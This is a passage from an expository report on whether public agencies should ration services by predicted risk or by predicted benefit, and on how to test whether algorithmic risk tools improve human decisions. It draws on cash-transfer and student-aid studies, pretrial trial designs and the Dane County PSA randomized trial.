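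*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) used this experiment to estimate how much of the gain from reminding everyone would have remained if the colleges could have reminded only half of the students. Choosing students at random would have kept half of the gain. Choosing those least likely to file without a reminder, which is risk ranking, would have kept less than a third. Choosing those with the largest treatment effects, as estimated by machine learning, would have kept about 68% (95% confidence interval 60% to 77%).

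The students least likely to file were apparently also hard to persuade, and a text message is a weak form of persuasion. For example, students who had dropped out before the reminders went out responded less than those still enrolled. Reminding the students *most* likely to file would have worked well, but the colleges could not have known that without the experiment.

The best method, one of the simplest, assumed that a reminder multiplies every student's odds of filing by the same factor. If that factor were 1.5, a student with a 50% chance of filing would rise to 60%, while one with a 10% chance would rise only to about 14% and one with a 90% chance to about 93%. The method therefore favored students with middling chances of filing, and it kept about 75% of the gain. Since reminders cost very little, a college should probably send them to everyone. The experiment is more useful as a warning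 to services that ration something expensive by giving it to the people with the worst predicted outcomes.

Cash is less likely to have this problem, because poor people can spend it on whatever they need most. In *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022) studied a cash program in rural Kenya run by the charity GiveDirectly, which Niehaus co-founded. Villages were randomly assigned to the program, and eligible households in them, those with thatched roofs, received about $1,000 each, or three-quarters of a typical household's annual spending.

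The team used 16 facts about each of 4,749 households, such as its size and assets, to predict how much the household would consume without the money and how much the money would raise its consumption. They then compared the poorest half by the first prediction with the half that would gain most by the second. The two halves could overlap. The poorest half consumed 45% less per person, but the transfers raised household consumption 64% more in the half expected to gain most. Assets and income showed the same trade-off.

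Household size was the best predictor of both poverty and gains. Larger households were less poor per person and gained more from the transfer, perhaps because they could spare someone to try a new business. On an index of food security, however, which counts things like skipped meals, the poorest half gained as much as the half expected to gain most. Haushofer and colleagues give this result less weight because every household got the same sum, so larger households had less to spend on each person's meals. But total food consumption rose about twice as much in the half expected to gain most as in the poorest half.

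In job services, risk and expected benefit may be unrelated. A US program requires unemployment benefit claimants to attend employment and training services if a model predicts that they will stay on benefits for a long time. Liu, Raji and colleagues describe a 2003 study by Black and colleagues of one such model, which scored claimants from 1 to 20 and predicted better than earlier models in other states. In general, the predicted time on benefits was unrelated to how much the services helped. A more accurate score would have identified the long-term unemployed more reliably, but would not have directed the services to the people they helped most.

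Courts are a more complicated case. Cook County, Illinois, once used a chart that recommended supervised release, which there means electronic monitoring, for defendants who scored high on risk of missing court or committing a new crime. Liu, Raji and colleagues estimate that monitoring reduced missed court dates slightly more among higher-risk defendants, which favors ranking by risk. But the estimated reductions were larger for White non-Hispanic defendants than for Black or White Hispanic defendants. A single risk cutoff would therefore put some Black defendants under monitoring that does relatively little to get them to court. The estimates come from ordinary court data, not an experiment, and Liu, Raji and colleagues do not think they are strong enough to settle policy.

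In homelessness services, cities have used the VI-SPDAT questionnaire to rank people by vulnerability, which Raji and colleagues interpret as the chance of returning to homelessness within two years without more support. Kube, Das and colleagues have studied assigning housing support by its estimated effect on each household instead, and compare this with existing practice on efficiency and equity. Raji and colleagues cite this research in arguing that ranking by expected benefit can achieve the largest average improvement when housing is scarce.

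These cases show that an agency cannot infer how much people will benefit from an intervention by looking at their risk, and that the error can be large enough to make a lottery better than ranking by risk. They do not show that people at high risk generally benefit least.

### When a forecast is enough to choose an action

The city in the worked example offers one kind of help, so it only has to decide who gets it. An agency that offers several kinds also has to decide which one to give each person. It cannot make that choice from a forecast alone, as Liu, Barocas and colleagues showed with the college that could offer tutoring or money.

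In their model, the value of a forecast also depends on the price of help. In the version with 16 students, a college with a perfect forecast tutors seven students to keep three, which is worthwhile only if tutoring a student costs less than 43% of the value of keeping one. With the math test, it tutors only four to keep three, which is worthwhile at up to 75% of that value. If the cost falls between those two limits, only a college using the math test should tutor.

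The best measurement for assigning tutoring would be what Liu, Barocas and colleagues call a pivotal measurement, which identifies students who lack the math skills and have no other problem. Every hour of tutoring would then go to someone it keeps in college. But this measurement is the worst of the three at predicting who will leave, because it misses everyone with a money problem.

Predicting who is at risk is enough when one action improves the outcome for everyone at risk, whatever the cause of their problem. Liu, Raji and colleagues suggest that giving people cash to prevent homelessness could come close to this. In Los Angeles County, researchers have used records from several public services to predict who will become homeless, so that the county can offer those people a sizable sum to spend on their most pressing needs. A person behind on rent and a person with a broken-down car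 can both use money. If the payments nearly always work, the county only needs to find the people at risk. If they work for some people and not for others, the county also needs to know who would benefit, like the city in the worked example.

### More places or better predictions

Both ranking rules take the number of places as given. An agency with money to spend could instead serve more people, and some recent theory suggests that this is often the better investment. Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, compares the two with what he calls the prediction-access ratio:

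prediction-access ratio = (gain from slightly more places) / (gain from slightly better prediction)

In his main model, the benefit of help varies across the population along a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The agency can serve a share α of the population. Its model explains a share γ² of the variation in benefit, and it serves the people with the highest predictions. The total gain per member of the population is then

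V = αμ + γσφ(z)

Here z is the cutoff on a standard bell curve that leaves a share α above it, and φ(z) is the height of the curve there. The first term, αμ, is the benefit the agency would achieve with a lottery, and the second is the benefit prediction adds. If benefits hardly vary, σ is close to zero and a lottery is nearly as good as any ranking.

When places are scarce and the average benefit is small compared with its spread, the ratio is roughly γ/α. For example, a model that explains 4% of the variation has a γ of 0.2. If the agency can serve 2% of the population (α = 0.02), the ratio is about 10. Places for another 1% of the population would then do about ten times as much good as raising γ by 0.01. In a second model, where the benefit is all or nothing, the ratio is usually higher still.

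These figures can overstate the advantage of expanding access, because the two steps differ in size. Going from 2% of the population to 3% enlarges the program by 50%, while raising γ from 0.20 to 0.21 is only a 5% increase. The advantage mostly disappears when the steps are proportionally equal. If the agency in this example raises γ by 10%, the second term of the formula grows by 10%. If it adds 10% more places, that term grows by about 8% and the first term by 10%. The choice therefore depends on what each step costs. Perdomo accepts this, and his rule is to expand access when the ratio is greater than the cost of the extra places divided by the cost of the better prediction.

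Perdomo also limits his result to help that is good for most people who might get it. For an invasive medical test, prediction is also needed to identify the people the test would harm. He assumes that the agency knows its costs and, most importantly for choosing between the two rankings, that its model predicts benefit. For an agency that ranks by risk, "better prediction" usually means a more accurate risk score, which his analysis does not cover. In the worked example, the city already knows each group's risk, so measuring it more precisely at the group level would prevent no further cases, while ranking by benefit would prevent 15 more with the same number of places.

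A second version of the argument applies to agencies that want to find the people at highest risk. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, measure success by the share of the worst-off whom an agency screens. They find that adding capacity raises this share at least as much as an equal-sized improvement in prediction when three conditions hold: the model explains between 15% and 85% of the variation in outcomes, the group the agency wants to reach makes up between 3% and 50% of the population, and the agency cannot screen more people than there are in that group. Improving prediction matters more when the model explains almost nothing, or when it is almost perfect and the agency has just enough capacity for everyone in need.

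They tested this on German records covering 274,515 jobseekers. About 15% of unemployment spells lasted more than a year, Germany's legal definition of long-term unemployment. Their model explained 15% of the variation in how long people were out of work, which is typical for this kind of forecast. If an employment office had screened the 10% of jobseekers with the highest predicted risk, it would have found 28% of the long-term unemployed. Screening 25% would have found 56%. To find three-quarters of them, it would have had to screen about 40%.

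The team also tried a decision tree that required at most four questions and fitted on one sheet of paper. It found between 1% and 8% fewer of the people at high risk, depending on how many the office could screen. An office might reasonably use the simple tree and spend the savings on another caseworker.

These results concern finding people, not whether the caseworker then helps them find a job. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues also count no burden on the jobseeker when an office screens someone who did not need it. Their comparison depends on prices as well. If extra capacity costs four times as much as an equal improvement in prediction, improving prediction becomes the better value in many more situations, though not when capacity is very small.

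*On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) describes the models behind this research as stylized, and extends the approach to trade-offs among the choices an agency makes when it designs an allocation system. One such choice is whether to rank individuals. A state could instead give extra money to its neediest schools and let each school spend it on everyone, and research on Wisconsin's dropout tool suggests that this could achieve much of what an individual score does. According to *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026), ranking individuals is the better choice in a model by Shirali and colleagues only when schools or neighborhoods differ little from each other and the budget is large. If most of the disadvantage is concentrated in a few schools, the state can learn most of what it needs to know from which school a student attends.

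### Priority to the worst-off

Risk ranking can also be defended on the moral ground that people in the greatest need should come first. Liu, Raji and colleagues note that this fits common intuitions about who deserves help.

In the worked example, helping the high-risk group prevents five cases of homelessness, while helping the middle group prevents 20. Giving priority to the high-risk group therefore makes sense only if the city considers each case prevented there more than four times as important as one prevented in the middle group. That could be right if the high-risk households include seriously ill people who would not survive long on the street. The city could include this judgment in the ranking by giving each household a weight, v, and helping those with the largest v × E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X].

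A weight of this kind applies to the benefit a household gets from the program. If help does nothing for a household, no weight can justify giving it a place, at least on the measured outcome. This is a serious problem for using risk ranking to favor the worst-off, because a person at high risk can be first in line, spend an hour answering sensitive questions, and get no benefit.

The risk of becoming homeless is also an imperfect measure of need, because it doesn't capture how bad homelessness would be for someone or how badly off they are today. A family with a 40% risk and a disabled child may have a stronger claim to help than a healthy adult with a 60% risk.

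Haushofer and colleagues worked out how much priority to the poor it would take to justify giving cash only to the poorest half. They gave an imaginary planner a welfare function in which an extra dollar counts for more the poorer its recipient is. Writing W for welfare and Δ for the effect of the transfer, the planner chooses the households with the largest value of

W(Y(0) + Δ) − W(Y(0))

This depends on both poverty and impact, and the curvature of W determines how much weight each gets. The team expresses that curvature as the value someone would place on a bet with an even chance of winning $100 or nothing. Someone who treats every dollar alike would value the bet at $50, and someone who cares more about avoiding poverty would value it at less. Laboratory estimates from Nairobi correspond to about $49. The planner would have to value the bet at no more than $36 to $38 to prefer the poorest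 half over the half expected to gain most.

A planner free to choose any mixture would take some households from each group. Even when the planner gave the poor the strongest priority the team considered, 41% to 64% of the chosen households were outside the poorest half, depending on whether the planner looked at income, assets or consumption. Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) conclude in the journal version of *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* that targeting by poverty alone is unattractive in this setting unless the planner's preferences are "extremely redistributive".

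This is good evidence against ranking by poverty alone, but it does not justify ranking by benefit alone. All the households in the study were poor enough to live under thatched roofs, and the gap between rich and poor would be wider in most places. The study also followed households for less than three years. Ranking by benefit is also a concern because households headed by widows and those with few working-age adults tended to gain less. If people gain little from help because they have been shut out of jobs or credit, ranking by benefit would deny them the help too.

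One response is to offer different help. Haushofer and colleagues suggest that the poorest households may need larger payments, longer support or an additional service. Raji and colleagues treat a gap between the two rankings as a warning that the existing help may not work for the people who need it most. In the worked example, a city that only compared the rankings would move its places to the middle group. The city should also ask why its support lowers the high-risk group's risk by only five points, and what a larger reduction would cost.

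Pretrial services have not settled the question either. Liu, Raji and colleagues quote guidance that courts should impose only the least restrictive conditions that reasonably ensure that a defendant returns and the community is safe. To follow it, a court must know what each condition achieves. Other guidance directs limited resources to the people least likely to succeed, which means ranking by risk. A court that tried to follow both would have no way to choose between a high-risk defendant whom supervision would not help and a moderate-risk defendant whom it would. Priority for an ankle monitor also does not benefit the riskiest defendants, so an argument for helping the worst-off first cannot justify it.

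### Why benefits are harder to estimate than risks

Ranking people by benefit requires estimating the difference between two risks, and chance errors in both estimates carry over into the difference. Suppose the city in the worked example first ran a trial with 100 helped and 100 unhelped households from each group, and the results happened to match the true rates exactly. Among unhelped households, the high-risk group's risk would be 20 points above the middle group's, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6 to 34, so the city could be fairly confident about which group was at higher risk. The middle group's estimated benefit would be 15 points larger than the high-risk group's, but with an interval from about −4 to 34. The city therefore couldn't be confident about which group benefited more, even though the middle group's true benefit is four times the high-risk group's.

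The real studies had many more people and still had this problem. When Athey and colleagues tested their machine-learning estimates on groups of students left out of the training data, the differences in estimated effect were too large. A student whose estimate was ten points above average would have had a true effect only about six to eight points above average. The estimates still ranked students better than chance. In Kenya, Haushofer and colleagues compared their newer method with ordinary regression, which agencies have often used to decide who qualifies for aid. The households chosen by regression gained less than half as much from the cash as predicted, and 20% less than the households chosen by the newer method.

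A poor estimate of benefit can therefore be worse than a good estimate of risk, if benefit does rise with risk. But an agency can use both. The best method in the student-aid experiment started with a forecast of who would file without a reminder, which is easy to estimate, and used the trial only to learn how the effect varied with that forecast. An agency that already has a risk score could do the same by offering help to randomly chosen people at every level of risk. It would then need to estimate only how benefit changes with risk, instead of thousands of individual effects. The approach fails if people with the same risk benefit very differently, as the tutoring example shows they can.

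Past help distorts risk scores too, as in the example of the chronically absent students. A model trained on all past cases estimates a mixture:

E[Y | X] = e × E[Y(1) | X] + (1 − e) × E[Y(0) | X]

Here e is the share of people with records X who got help, and the formula assumes that staff chose among them more or less at random. Suppose the city has helped three-quarters of the middle group for years. Its records will show that 25% of those households became homeless, because 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 40% = 25%. Their risk without help is 40%, but an official who relied on the 25% figure might move the support elsewhere.

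If a court has recently started sending reminders, a score based on older records will instead overstate how many defendants will miss their court dates. Liu, Raji and colleagues borrow the term "zombie predictions" for forecasts based on conditions that a reform has since changed.

Agencies can reduce both errors by recording what help each person got and estimating the risk with and without it. A randomized trial makes this much easier, because the agency can measure baseline risk directly in the people who did not get help. But an agency loses this comparison group once it helps everyone above a cutoff and no one below it. It could keep learning by allotting a few places by lottery among people near the cutoff, where its estimates give it little reason to prefer one person to another.

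## How to test whether a tool improves human decisions

An agency can calculate a risk score's accuracy from old records before any official has seen the score, but this doesn't show whether the score improves decisions. Officials may ignore it, follow it when it is wrong, or override it when it is right. To find out, an agency has to compare the decisions officials make with the tool to those they make without it.

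### Outcomes that past decisions hide

A tool's accuracy is hard to measure on past cases because earlier decisions leave gaps in the data, a problem known as selective labels. *The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues, introduced the term and uses bail as an example.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a microlending company that wanted to improve its loan decisions with machine learning. If a loan officer had approved an application that the model would have refused, the company could check whether the borrower repaid. But it could not tell whether the model was right about applications it would have approved and officers had refused, because those loans were never made.

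*Ground(less) Truth* (2023) describes the same gap in child protection, where agencies observe some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, only for reports they screen in. A model trained on those reports learns about families whose cases call screeners already thought worth investigating. According to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), such a model estimates how likely a harm is among people for whom a human has already predicted it, rather than how likely it is in general.

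Analysts often assume that people whose outcomes are hidden would have behaved like others with similar records, as Kleinberg and colleagues did for New York's jailed defendants. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) notes a further difficulty when the official sees information the algorithm lacks. In Dane County, Wisconsin, for example, the judge reads a police officer's sworn account of the incident, which the risk assessment does not use.

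### Choosing what to compare

| Design | What it compares | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Randomizing cases | The same workers' cases with and without the score | Workers may apply what they learn from the score to cases without it |
| Randomizing workers or offices | Workers who have the score and workers who don't | It needs many workers or offices |
| Before and after | One agency before and after it adopts the tool | Other things may change at the same time |
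| Score threshold | People just above and just below a cutoff | The result holds only near the cutoff |
| Differences between judges | Similar cases before strict and lenient judges | It tests judges' decisions, not the effect of showing them a score |

Randomizing which cases come with the tool's advice lets researchers compare the same person's decisions with and without it. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial in Dane County in which a court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived. The judge got the risk assessment only if the number was even, and prosecutors could not manipulate the numbering. The same judge heard both sets of cases, so differences between judges could not explain the results. A court can run such a trial even where the law does not let an algorithm decide, because the judge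 still makes every decision.

Giving some workers the score in every case and others in no cases is closer to what would happen if the agency adopted the tool. But cases decided by the same judge tend to have similar results, so they provide less information than the same number of independent cases. Suppose 20 judges hear 100 cases each, and 5% of the variation in their decisions comes from differences between judges. The 2,000 cases then provide about as much information as 336 independent ones, by the standard formula. If colleagues discuss their cases, the agency may have to randomize whole offices, which leaves even fewer units to compare.

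Once everyone is using a tool, a before-and-after comparison may be the only way to test it. This comparison can mislead because agencies seldom change one thing at a time. Liu, Raji and colleagues note that agencies often adopt risk tools alongside wider reforms, which could themselves reduce the number of people in jail. It helps to compare the change with the trend in places that did not adopt the tool, if the trends would otherwise have been the same.

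A threshold comparison, such as the study of Wisconsin's dropout labels, is more convincing. But Wisconsin school staff could see the scores of students on both sides of the cutoff, so the study estimated the effect of the "high risk" label, not the effect of giving schools the scoring system.

Kleinberg and colleagues compared strict and lenient judges in New York. This kind of comparison can show that an algorithm ranks defendants better than judges do, but not how judges would respond to the ranking.

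### Counting errors that nobody can observe

A court that randomizes cases still cannot know whether the people it detained would have returned to court if released, so it cannot count needless detentions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for measuring how much the score changes the number of errors without measuring the number itself.

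Let D = 1 if the judge detains a defendant and D = 0 if the judge releases them. Let Y(0) = 1 if the defendant would miss court when released, and Y(0) = 0 if they would return. The court observes this outcome, as Y, only for people the judge releases. The judge can make two kinds of error:

- A mistaken release, with probability P(D = 0, Y = 1)
- A needless detention, with probability P(D = 1, Y(0) = 0)

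The judge either detains or releases each person who would return, so

P(D = 1, Y(0) = 0) = P(Y(0) = 0) − P(D = 0, Y = 0)

Nobody knows P(Y(0) = 0), the share of all defendants who would return if released. But chance determined which cases came with the score, so this share is the same in both arms of the trial, apart from random variation. It cancels when the court subtracts one arm from the other. Writing Δ for the figure with the score minus the figure without it,

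ΔP(D = 1, Y(0) = 0) = −ΔP(D = 0, Y = 0)

In other words, if judges with the score release fewer people who return, they must be detaining more people who would have returned. The share of defendants who are released and return is 1 − P(D = 1) − P(D = 0, Y = 1). Substituting this and adding the change in mistaken releases gives the change in the misclassification rate, which is the share of all decisions that are wrong:

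Δ misclassification rate = 2 × ΔP(D = 0, Y = 1) + ΔP(D = 1)

The court can observe everything on the right-hand side. Here are invented figures for a trial with 1,000 cases in each arm:

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Detained | 250 | 300 |
| Released and missed court | 150 | 120 |
| Released and returned | 600 | 580 |

The formula gives 2 × (−3) + 5 = −1, so errors fall by one percentage point. Counting people gives the same answer. For every 1,000 cases, there are 30 fewer mistaken releases with the score, but 20 more needless detentions because 20 fewer of the people who would return are released. In total, there are ten fewer errors.

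The total number of errors remains unknown because we don't know how many defendants would miss court if released. If 200 of every 1,000 would, the judges make 350 errors without the score and 340 with it. If 400 would, they make 150 errors without the score and 140 with it.

A real court could not be confident in such a small change after 2,000 cases. The 95% confidence interval in this example runs from a fall of about seven points to a rise of about five. At the same rates, the court would need roughly 40,000 cases in each arm for the interval to exclude zero.

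### Assumptions and value judgments

The calculation assumes that the score affects the defendant only through the judge's decision. That would be false if a judge told defendants they were predicted to miss court and this led some of them to attend. The calculation also requires researchers to choose at random which cases come with a score, and every kind of case must have some chance of being in either group. Ben-Michael and colleagues extend the method to studies without random assignment, but researchers must then assume that they have recorded everything that influenced both which cases came with a score and what happened next.

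The formula also treats a missed court date and a needless detention as equally bad. A court that disagrees can count each needless detention as ℓ missed court dates:

Δ loss = (1 + ℓ) × ΔP(D = 0, Y = 1) + ℓ × ΔP(D = 1)

In the example, the score prevents 30 missed court dates but causes 20 needless detentions. It therefore reduces the total loss if ℓ is less than 1.5 and increases it if ℓ is more. D'Amour points out that the two kinds of error may harm different people, since a lender loses money when a borrower defaults and a wrongful refusal harms the applicant. A court should not leave the choice of ℓ to its statisticians, because a needless detention mainly harms the defendant. But the statisticians can report the values of ℓ for which the trial shows that the score reduces the total loss, those for which it shows an increase, and those for which the result is inconclusive.

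A more basic limitation is that the method evaluates a decision only by what would happen if the judge released the defendant. Imai and colleagues instead consider what would happen under each decision. They call a case safe if the defendant would behave well either way, preventable if only the stricter decision would avoid the harm, and risky if the harm would occur either way. Risky cases are possible in Dane County because the judge there chooses between cash bail and release on a signed promise to return, and a defendant who pays bail can still miss court.

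The misclassification rate counts cash bail for a risky defendant as correct, even though the bail prevents nothing. The rate measures how well officials' decisions match baseline risk, not how much good the decisions do. Estimating effects separately for safe, preventable and risky cases requires stronger assumptions. But an agency can simply compare how often the harm occurs in each arm of the trial, and it should report the comparison alongside the misclassification rate.

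### Why the trial cannot measure the algorithm alone

This kind of trial cannot measure how well the algorithm would do without a judge, because the algorithm doesn't make the decisions in any arm. The court can calculate what the algorithm would have recommended in every case, but if the judge detained someone the algorithm would have released, the court doesn't know what would have happened after release.

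In the 1,000 invented cases without the score, suppose the algorithm would have detained 80 people whom the judges released, of whom 30 missed court, and released 100 people whom the judges detained. Detaining those 80 would have prevented 30 mistaken releases but added 50 needless detentions, a net increase of 20 errors. Overall, the algorithm would have made 80 fewer errors than the judges if all 100 of the people it released would have returned to court, and 120 more if none would have. Its error rate could therefore be anywhere from eight percentage points lower than the judges' to 12 points higher.

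D'Amour gives the width of this range for a single arm as (1 + ℓ) × P(D = 1, A = 0), where A = 0 means the algorithm would release. Here the width is 2 × 10%, or 20 points. A second arm can narrow the range, because judges who see the score may release some people they would otherwise have detained. If the whole range lies on one side of zero, the court knows which does better. The method works for any algorithm that can be run on the old cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues used it to compare a large language model with a human judge.

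### When one case affects another

These calculations assume that showing the score in one case does not affect the decision in another. But a judge who sees scores in half of her cases may learn what a high-risk record looks like and apply that to the other half, so those cases would no longer show what she would do without the tool. Or she may ignore the scores because she wants to treat all her cases alike.

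Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, model how the design of a trial could change a judge's behavior. Let J be the probability that the judge follows a recommendation that she would otherwise have disagreed with. In one version, J rises with exposure:

J = b + a × (share of past cases in which she saw the score)

Suppose b is 0.2, a is 0.6, and following every recommendation would raise the detention rate by 20 points. If a trial shows the judge the score in half of her cases, J settles at 0.5 and the detention rate in those cases rises by 10 points. If the court then shows her the score in every case, J rises to 0.8 and the detention rate rises by 16 points, so the trial would have underestimated the effect by more than a third.

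Limited capacity can bias the estimate in the other direction. In a second model, decision-makers respond less as they see more high-risk flags. A counselor with time for five students a week might act on every flag during a trial that showed her half of them, but not after the school started showing her all of them. The trial would then overstate the effect of full adoption.

The third model covers alert fatigue, in which workers stop responding to a tool after seeing it make mistakes. The model is plausible for nurses, who soon discover when a sepsis alert was false. It fits bail less well, because judges don't find out right away whether a defendant returns to court, and never find out what a jailed defendant would have done.

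Raji and Liu applied their models to data from Dane County and found that changing how often simulated judges saw the score could change its estimated effect on decisions as much as tenfold for one group of defendants. That figure depends on the behavior they assumed, so it shows only that the problem could be large.

Imai and colleagues tested for spillovers between cases in Dane County and found none that were significant. But their test reshuffled the order of the cases without changing the share that came with a score. Raji and Liu argue that the test therefore could not detect whether a judge responds to that share. Their objection is sound, and resolving it requires randomizing judges as well as cases, so that some judges see the score more often than others.

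When capacity is limited, helping one person can also affect another. If a score helps families in one group of a trial get the last places in a program, families in the comparison group lose those places, and the transfer shows up as a gain in the trial's results. Liu, Raji and colleagues cite a digital health program that did well in a pilot but not in a larger trial, because it had too few staff to reach everyone promptly.

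### Effects that change with repeated use

Workers may also respond differently to a tool after months of using it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, separate four effects that a single average would combine. The following invented figures are for caseworkers who have reached their 100th case:

| Experience with the tool | Correct decisions |
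|---|---|
| Never had it | 70% |
| Has it for the first time | 76% |
| Has had it in every case | 72% |
| Had it in every earlier case but not this one | 66% |

The immediate effect is a gain of six points (76 − 70). The habituation effect is a loss of four points (72 − 76), because workers who are used to the tool get less out of it. Together they make up the global effect, a gain of two points (72 − 70). The skilling effect is a loss of four points (66 − 70), so workers who lose the tool do worse than those who never had it. An agency that measured only the global effect would see a small improvement. It would not learn that retraining might recover the four points lost to habituation, or that decisions would suffer if the system went down.

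To measure all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" trial. Some workers always have the tool, some never have it, some start using it at randomly chosen times, and the rest begin with it and stop using it at randomly chosen times. A trial with five periods needs at least ten workers to fill every group, and far more to give precise results.

They compared the double wedge with randomizing cases, using simulated workers who followed the tool more the longer they used it. Randomizing cases understated the benefit, because workers who saw the tool in only some of their cases got used to it more slowly, but its estimates varied less by chance. The double wedge needed about 3,700 workers to give a better estimate of the average global effect when habituation was weak, but only about 175 when it was strong.

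In these simulations, following the tool more often improved decisions, because it was usually right and the workers had no special ability to spot its mistakes. Experienced caseworkers may have that ability, in which case growing reliance on the tool could make their decisions worse. When Wang and Baiocchi simulated alert fatigue instead, randomizing cases overstated the tool's benefit.

Few public agencies have enough workers for the double wedge. It is often more realistic to give some workers the tool for the whole trial and others not at all, and to run the trial long enough for habits to form. This design measures the global effect but cannot separate it into its parts, so the agency should also interview workers about how their use of the tool has changed.

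Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials of algorithmic assistance, in papers published between January 2023 and June 2026. Every trial included people who used a tool more than once, but only 51 examined whether the tool's effects changed with repeated use or persisted after workers lost it. The median trial had 89 decision-makers, and three-quarters of the trials took place in a laboratory or used hypothetical cases. The counts are approximate because an AI research tool searched for and screened the papers and extracted the data, which one researcher then checked and corrected.

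### The records an agency must keep

To use any of these designs, an agency needs to record each person's score, the decision made about them, the service they got, and the outcome.

The agency should record whether the official saw the tool's score and save the score as it stood when the official decided, because later updates to the model or the person's file could change it. In a trial, the agency should calculate and store the score even when the official doesn't see it. Otherwise the agency cannot compare how officials treat people with the same score when they see the score and when they don't, or estimate how the algorithm would do alone.

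The agency has to record the decision and the service separately because one does not always lead to the other. Ben-Michael and colleagues note that some people in Dane County pay their cash bail and go free. Others stay in jail even though the judge ordered their release on a signature, for example because immigration authorities have asked the jail to hold them. Similarly, a counselor may refer a student to a tutoring program that has no places left.

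With all four records, an agency can tell whether a tool is failing because officials don't act on the score, because the program has too few places, or because the help itself doesn't work.

Where possible, the agency should follow everyone it scored, including people it turned away. A school district can usually find out if a student graduated, even when no counselor stepped in. But a child-protection agency knows less about families it never investigated, and learning more could mean watching them more closely. Liu, Raji and colleagues warn that such data collection can raise serious privacy and consent problems, so an agency should first see what it can learn from records it already holds.

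## Randomized trials in pretrial courts

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) by giving it to court officials in a randomly chosen half of their cases. Dozens of US jurisdictions use this risk tool to help decide what happens to people between arrest and trial. Harvard Law School's Access to Justice Lab designed the trial with the county, whose leaders were worried about racial disparities. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) recounts that campaigners had cited figures showing that 48% of people in the county's jail were Black, while the county's population was about 5% Black.

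### From nine facts to a recommendation

Researchers with funding from Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, finished developing the PSA in 2013. They wanted a tool that any US court could use without interviewing the arrested person. The PSA uses the person's age and eight facts about the current charge and criminal history, but not race or gender. A points formula turns these facts into two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of failure to appear and one for the risk of arrest for a new crime. The tool also flags people with a high risk of arrest for a new violent crime.

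A second formula, the Decision Making Framework, turns the scores into a recommendation about bail and supervision. Every jurisdiction calculates the scores the same way but writes its own framework to reflect its laws, policies and resources. The same scores could therefore lead to opposite recommendations in two courts.

In Dane County, the printout went to a commissioner, the judicial officer at a person's first hearing after arrest. The commissioner could order cash bail or a signature bond, which requires no payment, and did not have to follow the recommendation. PBS Wisconsin described a hearing for a man who had three pending misdemeanor cases and had missed a court date. The prosecution asked for $300 in cash bail and the defense for a signature bond. The commissioner called it "a close call", said he would go along with the PSA and ordered the signature bond.

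The lawyers on both sides saw the printout whenever the commissioner did, so the trial tested the effect of giving the tool to the whole courtroom. Some of that effect could have come through the lawyers' arguments.

### Decisions changed and outcomes did not

The Lab's interim report, from August 2020, covers 2,262 arrests in the trial's first year, with one year of follow-up. That was roughly a fifth of the information the trial would eventually produce. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the final results, which cover all 30 months with two years of follow-up.

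In the final results, commissioners who had the PSA moved modestly toward its recommendations. They ordered cash bail more often for people with high scores and less often for people with low scores. These are their decisions for people who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime:

| Decision | With the PSA | Without the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 45% | 58% |
| Cash bail of $500 or less | 30% | 19% |
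| Higher cash bail | 25% | 23% |

The differences in the first two rows are statistically significant.

Griffin and colleagues found no significant difference between cases with and without the PSA in new criminal activity, failures to appear, new violent crime, days in jail before the case ended, or racial fairness. Across all scores, new criminal activity occurred before the case ended in 28% of cases with the PSA and 27% of cases without it. The researchers conclude that the PSA brought none of the hoped-for improvements and did no harm.

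The result for days in jail matters as much as the result for crime. A county could reasonably adopt a tool that left crime and court attendance unchanged if it kept fewer people in jail, but the PSA did not do that in Dane County.

One likely reason is that the changes in decisions went in both directions. Ben-Michael and colleagues report that, among 1,891 first arrests in the interim data, commissioners imposed cash bail in 25.2% of cases without the PSA and 25.6% with it. The tool affected who got cash bail but hardly affected how many people got it, so Liu and colleagues can call its overall effect on decisions negligible even though decisions at particular scores changed. Bail decisions also varied much less when commissioners had the PSA, according to the interim report. Some people may value that consistency for its own sake, but it does not show that the decisions were better.

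*End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019) announced that Dane County would print the PSA for every eligible defendant in custody from January 3, 2020. That date was seven months before the trial's interim report and four years before the county's Community Justice Council heard the final results. The county has since begun a wider review of its pretrial process, according to WisPolitics' *Dane County selected for strategic pretrial planning project*.

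### Why outcomes stayed the same

Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations as their best guesses. The first is that the PSA did not separate high-risk from low-risk people well. Among people who spent at least one day out of jail, those with higher scores missed court only slightly more often than those with lower scores, and the pattern was similar for new crimes.

This comparison may understate the PSA's accuracy. If people with high scores spent more of the period in jail, they had fewer chances to miss a court date or commit new crimes outside, which are the outcomes the PSA predicts.

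The second explanation is that bail itself did little to change behavior. For example, Griffin and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave with a signature bond but not with low cash bail. The other 95% would behave the same way whatever the commissioner decided.

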